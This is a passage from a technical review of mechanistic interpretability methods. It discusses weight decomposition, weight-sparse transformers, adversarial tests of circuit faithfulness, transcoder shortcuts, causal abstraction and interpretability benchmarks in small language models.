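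The test should also discourage feature splitting. Suppose one mechanism for mathematics were split into an algebra piece and a geometry piece. On a text about algebra, the geometry piece would count as unnecessary, so adding or removing it would have to leave the output unchanged. But if the two pieces read similar directions, adding or removing the geometry piece would change the output, and training would penalise the split.

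### A small language model in pieces

Earlier versions of the method had handled toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and compared VPD's pieces with features from ordinary and cross-layer transcoders. For a given number of active units, the pieces preserved the model's output better under standard training, and they showed less feature splitting. They were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, so their advantage is that they follow the model more closely. The comparison comes from the method's inventors and covers one small model.

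The attention results are more novel. An attention layer's query matrix produces the queries for all its heads, so a single piece of it can serve several heads. Write $u_c^h$ for the part of a query piece's output that goes to head $h$, and use a prime for the key pieces. Leaving out any adjustment for position, the head's score is

$$s^h = \sum_{c,c'} (v_c \cdot x_q)\,(v'_{c'} \cdot x_k)\,(u_c^h \cdot u'^{\,h}_{c'})$$

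The last factor depends only on the weights and measures how strongly a query piece and a key piece interact in that head. It plays the same role as $M_{ij}$ does for pairs of dictionary features, but the pieces are parts of the model and leave no reconstruction error.

The group found that attention pieces typically span several heads and have specific roles. For example, one query piece is active on certain forms of the verb "to be" and combines with a key piece to detect "it" followed by such a verb, as in "it is raining". The same query piece also interacts with a second key piece, in a mostly overlapping role. Other pieces together attend to the previous token. These findings support Jermyn and colleagues' suspicion that many attention behaviours don't belong to single heads.

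As a proof of concept, Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand. They rewrote the part of the model's procedure that predicts emotions, using what they had learned about the pieces, and report that the model changed in the way they intended. Successful edits are good evidence that someone understands a mechanism, since they require predicting what new weights will do. One edit to one small model is still a modest test. (The section "Testing whether a recovered graph is the network's algorithm" describes an experiment on how the model chooses a pronoun for a princess.)

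The most obvious limit is scale, since the model has about half as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. Each piece also lies within a single weight matrix, so a mechanism that runs through several layers consists of many pieces. The group has a method for clustering the pieces but rarely used it, because individual pieces were usually interpretable.

The other limit is that VPD splits matrices but not the nonlinear steps, where a neuron responds to the total input from all the pieces. If two pieces each supply 0.6 and the neuron's threshold is 1, the neuron fires only when both are present, and neither piece contains that rule. The importances provide some clues. For a member with a large basket, the "both" version of the delivery-fee program needs both conditions for free delivery, while the "either" version needs only one, and which one it needs is arbitrary. Recovering the rule would require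 comparing the importances across many inputs. The group has investigated how its pieces interact through nonlinearities only in a preliminary way.

Neurons and weight components might suit different parts of a model. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that no single tool will prove best. He considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable, and expects parameter decomposition to be most useful for attention.

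### Training a model to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the problem by training small transformers on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has only a few input and output connections, so the model cannot spread a computation over thousands of them.

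They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end quoted text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller on average than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. In the first layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the current position. The model then outputs a mark of the same type. This description specifies the variables and the operation at each step without using supernodes.

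Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this mechanism that a long list would dilute the average and cause a failure, and they confirmed that long lists could make the model close too few brackets. Few of the circuits from ordinary language models have allowed such a prediction.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. At a given model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

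Studying a sparse model also explains only that model. To learn about an existing model, the team trained a sparse one alongside it and learned mappings that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. They could then change an interpretable unit in the sparse model and produce a corresponding change in the existing one. They describe these results as preliminary.

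## Testing whether a recovered graph is the network's algorithm

Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model into weight components. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the smallest set of components that would still make this prediction, and found a set of six. With all other components removed, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

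The six components form two short pathways. One uses an attention layer to carry the information that the person is female from "princess" to the position of "lost". The other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. The same six components predict "her" after "The lady lost". Someone who tested this graph only by running it would probably conclude that the model chooses the pronoun this way.

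If the other components are irrelevant to this prediction, it shouldn't matter whether they are absent, present or partly present. The team tested this by adding them back in random amounts, and then in amounts that an optimiser chose to damage the prediction most. They also ran a second search, which required the selected components to keep predicting "her" despite such attacks, and it kept 150 components.

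| Components used | Probability of "her", graph of 6 | Probability of "her", graph of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the graph | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Others added in random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others added in adversarial amounts | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six components can make "her" likely but can't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. Removing all the other components at once hides this because it removes those pathways too.

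The six components are therefore sufficient for the output, which is a weaker property than mechanistic faithfulness. They give "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model, which is a reason to doubt that they are faithful. The search optimized for a high probability of "her" rather than a match with the model, so it could discard components that lower that probability. The larger graph's components also exceed the model's figure, giving "her" a probability of 1.000 when they run alone.

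A graph like this can also lead to false predictions about experiments. On the text `<u, v>`, the model predicts the closing bracket with a probability of 0.547, and the team found a graph of 158 components for this prediction. Removing the graph's second-layer attention outputs at "v" from the full model cuts the probability to 0.015. When the graph runs alone, removing them leaves the probability at about 1.000, so they look unnecessary. With them removed, the graph's probability falls to 0.021 only when an adversary controls the remaining components.

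A graph that survives these attacks still isn't an algorithm. It is an attribution graph, which records influences, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues want a computational graph, from which someone could calculate the output. The recorded influences can also be wrong. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two positions with otherwise equal scores, and one feature raises the score of the first by 6. The first position then gets 99.8% of the attention, and a small change in its score hardly alters this. The gradient estimate for removing the feature is therefore a drop of only about 1.5 percentage points, but the attention would actually fall to 50%.

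### How strict the test should be

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the need for adversarial ablation with a deliberately useless decomposition. It has one component for each text in the training data, which produces the right output on that text and is marked as unimportant on all the others. One more component makes the sum equal the original weights. Each text then needs only one component to produce the right output, but the components are just a lookup table. The adversary exposes this by switching on components for other texts, which ruins the output.

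The test also matters for combining explanations. If one set of components explains the princess sentence and another explains a sentence about brackets, we want the two sets together to explain both. This works only if the components for brackets don't disturb the pronoun. The team repeated the pronoun experiment with "The prince lost his crown" and got a graph of 160 components, 95 of which appear at the same positions in the princess graph. This overlap is encouraging, but the team did not try to explain either graph completely.

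But an adversary can exploit interference that would never matter in practice. Thousands of unused components may each add a little noise, and an optimiser can select those whose noise points the same way. Gross and colleagues met a similar difficulty in their proofs, where the worst case assumed that small errors line up, although in fact they don't. In a toy case from the princess experiment paper, requiring complete robustness would rule out a decomposition that people would intuitively accept.

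Their own decomposition fails a sufficiently strong attack. They measured the KL divergence between its output probabilities and the original model's, which is zero when the two match. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Whether an explanation counts as faithful therefore depends on the strength of the attack used to test it.

The team suggests that researchers choose the strength of the test based on the ablations and inputs they expect to care about. This is reasonable for editing a model, but it leaves no fixed standard for saying that a graph is the model's algorithm. The six-component graph does badly by almost any standard, since the attack on it took only four steps. However, the adversary controlled nearly all of the model's components, so the result doesn't show that every component missing from the graph matters on ordinary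 text.

### Transcoders that compute the same thing differently

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by another method, because its training rewards accurate outputs and few active features. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple case. His network replaces every entry of a vector with its absolute value, using two neurons per entry:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

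A transcoder trained on random sparse vectors learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that contributes

$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. It recognises $p$ and writes $p$. The sparsity penalty favours this because one active feature can do the work of three, but the network has no special treatment of $p$.

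The difference shows up when the input changes slightly. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the feature's activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so its output is correct. If the second entry drops to 0.9, the network lowers only the second output. But the feature's activation also drops to 0.9, which lowers all three outputs unless other features compensate. An attribution graph would wrongly show each of the three outputs depending on all three inputs.

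Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. It adds a penalty whenever the transcoder's Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to each input, differs from the MLP's:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorised feature, though it left some of the other features slightly distorted. Olah doesn't think a transcoder for a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because some of the MLP's responses are side effects of superposition. He also warns that a transcoder might learn to manipulate its gradients. He presents the note as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

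He also gives a reason to expect only limited departures from the original algorithm. Ordinary transcoders have to match the network's state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that hold the same data in memory after every step are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom to depart from the original, because a feature that reads from an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones.

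*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows what can happen. The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. Its first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The other two neurons, $g$ and $h$, do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer computes $\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

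A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detect one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and write the final answer directly. Four more handle cases in which a pair matches. The resulting graph shows a one-step lookup table, although the network takes two steps and fails if the connection between its layers is cut. Training separate transcoders for each layer recovered the second step.

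The LessWrong post on the same research attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which increases little when an active feature writes to more layers. The usual CLT penalty depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers therefore has a penalty of $\sqrt4 = 2$, whereas four separate features, each writing with strength 1 to one layer, have a total penalty of 4. The loss therefore favours moving computation into early features, whether or not the network does it there.

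The researchers looked for the same bias in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders trained in a similar way had roughly equal numbers in each layer. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the CLT's contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while the separate transcoders' contributions were spread evenly across layers.

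The two tools also led to different explanations of how Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With separate transcoders, features for lists of present-tense verbs helped predict "sell". These features responded to 11 of 20 new texts containing such lists and to none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no matching features in the CLT, whose graph suggested that the model had memorised the phrase.

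This is good evidence that the verb features affect the output, but it doesn't show which graph is right. The post acknowledges that the model might use a shallow lookup, and that the step in between might be an artifact of the separate transcoders. One commenter thought the licence example showed only that this CLT had missed a feature. Another had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with a separate penalty on each layer's decoder, which should remove the bias, and saw little change in the distribution of active features across layers.

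A third commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. One of the researchers replied that two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The commenter's criterion is enough for predicting outputs, but someone who wants to edit the network, or learn whether it calculates an intermediate result, also needs the graph to match the network's method.

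The post proposes checking a shortcut by breaking the connection between the layers it skips. The behaviour should persist if those layers merely reinforce one feature, but fail if a later layer transforms what an earlier one computed. This test would be useful for the Copenhagen graph, in which a CLT replaced a seven-step chain with first-layer features.

### Testing a circuit and testing an algorithm

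Researchers commonly judge a circuit by three criteria from Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of how GPT-2 Small predicts a name. Let $F(C)$ be the performance of circuit $C$ with the rest of the model ablated, and $F(M)$ the performance of the whole model.

- **Faithfulness:** $F(C)$ is close to $F(M)$.
- **Completeness:** removing any group of parts $K$ from both the circuit and the model has similar results, so $F(C \setminus K)$ is close to $F(M \setminus K)$.
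- **Minimality:** for every part of the circuit, there is some group $K$ such that removing the part matters once $K$ is gone.

Suppose a model has two routes, each sufficient to produce the right answer. A circuit with only one of them is faithful but incomplete, because removing that route breaks the circuit while the model still works. A circuit with both routes is complete, and it is also minimal because each route becomes necessary once the other is removed. A simpler test that removed one part at a time would have discarded both.

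These criteria concern which parts belong in the circuit, but they don't test claims about what those parts compute. Causal abstraction tests such claims by changing an intermediate variable in both the network and a proposed algorithm, then comparing the results.

As an example, take a network that receives four objects and reports whether the statement "the first two match" has the same truth value as "the last two match". Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use this task with small vectors as the objects. One proposed algorithm first computes $L$, whether the left pair matches, and $R$, whether the right pair matches, and then compares them. To test whether certain activations represent $L$, a researcher performs an interchange intervention:

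1. Run the network on a base input, such as (A, A, B, C). Here $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input, such as (D, E, F, F), where $L$ is false.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the activations thought to represent $L$ with those from the source input.

In the algorithm, $L$ is now false and $R$ is still false, so the answer becomes yes. The network should also switch to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm agree. The swaps from Texas to California and between months follow the same principle.

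A strict version of causal abstraction assigns each variable of the algorithm its own neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states this as a division of the network's variables into blocks, with one block for each variable of the algorithm and one for everything unused. A map converts the values in each algorithm variable's block into a value of that variable. Networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually allow a transformation of the activations first. Distributed alignment search, for example, trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping a few of the new coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

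### Several explanations can pass

Passing these tests would settle the matter if only one explanation could do so. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to try every candidate. One network computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons. XOR has several possible recipes, including

$$(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } (a \text{ AND } b) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (a \text{ AND NOT } b) \text{ OR } (b \text{ AND NOT } a)$$

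The two recipes use different intermediate variables. When both inputs are true, both inner terms are true in the left recipe and false in the right one.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits and found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input when run alone. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of each circuit's neurons and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Separately, they started from two candidate algorithms, and both achieved perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 ways to map these algorithms onto the network, even after excluding mappings contained in others.

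As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce them further.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it gives unusually little evidence for choosing between explanations. For this reason, the team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone, although those layers were still tiny.

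Méloux and colleagues consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each serves its purpose. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions. This view works less well for an engineer deciding which intermediate variable to change. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, because simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They recommend testing each explanation in several ways and using stricter causal criteria that also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

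Later work finds multiple circuits in language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, under assumptions about how their contributions add up. Suppose four parts add 3, 3, 2 and 2 to the right answer's score, and a total of 5 is enough to beat every other answer. One circuit can consist of a 3 and a 2, and another of the remaining 3 and 2, so the two circuits share no parts. The completeness test would reject both, because removing either one leaves the other, which is enough to produce the right answer.

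Papers disagree about how much such differences matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It found circuits with different parts that were functionally interchangeable, so the apparent specialisation was an artefact of the search. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven choices that an analyst might reasonably make, and reported that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. If that holds more widely, two competent analysts could give different accounts of the same model.

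The number of alternatives also depends on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Unlike the results from toy networks, this finding gives researchers some idea of where a single explanation is most likely to hold.

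### When every algorithm fits

The choice of transformation before an interchange intervention also matters. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few conditions, researchers who allow any invertible transformation, however complicated, can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. The main conditions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible output.

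If the activations identify the input, a complicated enough transformation can compute what the algorithm would have computed from that input. After a swap, it can then produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The transformation does the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

This can happen in practice, even in networks that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They tested an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible nonlinear transformation, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models, which have learned nothing about names or sentences.

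With linear transformations, the accuracy followed the model's own ability more closely during training, and approached 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear representations, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who insist on linear transformations may miss variables that a network stores in another way, but if they allow nonlinear ones, a perfect score may mean nothing.

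The best reply comes from one of the paper's own experiments. When the team tested the transformation on names missing from its training data, accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a matching transformation exists, but not that anyone can learn one that works on new inputs. Testing on new names, and on randomly initialised models as a control, would therefore catch some false matches. It would miss others, because the transformations did generalise to new test sentences when the names had appeared in the training data.

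*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a 2025 philosophy paper, accepts that without constraints every network implements every algorithm. It connects this problem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system would count as running a program under simple definitions of what that means.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that requiring a linear transformation isn't always a strong enough constraint. Some linear transformations can link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject ended up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The real variable might still exist in the model in nonlinear form, so a failed or spurious match doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is wrong.

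### What circuit benchmarks measure

A benchmark lets researchers compare methods by testing them on the same tasks with the same metrics. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), has two tracks covering four tasks and five models. One track evaluates methods for finding circuits. The other uses interchange interventions to score methods for finding where a model stores a given variable.

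The circuit track tests circuits of many sizes and uses two scores, one for how well a circuit performs and one for how closely it matches the full model's behavior. In cases like the princess graph, a circuit that gives the right answer more confidently than the model does well on performance but scores lower on resemblance. Neither score involves searching for the most damaging combination of ablations, so a circuit can do well on both and still fail an adversarial test.

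On the variable track, distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than individual neurons. Alignment search did better partly because it trains on examples of the variable it has to find, while an SAE does not. Still, the results give little reason to expect dictionary features to match a model's variables without further work.

Newer tests examine whether a circuit describes a task in general. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two requirements. Circuits should be consistent (similar across inputs for the same task) and specific (different for unrelated tasks). Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific, because they contained mostly the same MLP layers whatever the task. Circuits made of neurons did differ between tasks, but they also differed between inputs for the same task.

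Replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others that represent the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) develops guarantees that a circuit will remain stable under such changes. A stable circuit is easier to reproduce, but it can still be wrong, because a search can repeat the same mistake every time, as the toy CLT's bias toward shortcuts illustrates.

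According to *Explanation Multiplicity*, Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores change considerably with seemingly minor choices about how to ablate the rest of the model. A faithfulness score of 90% is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state what they replaced the ablated parts with.
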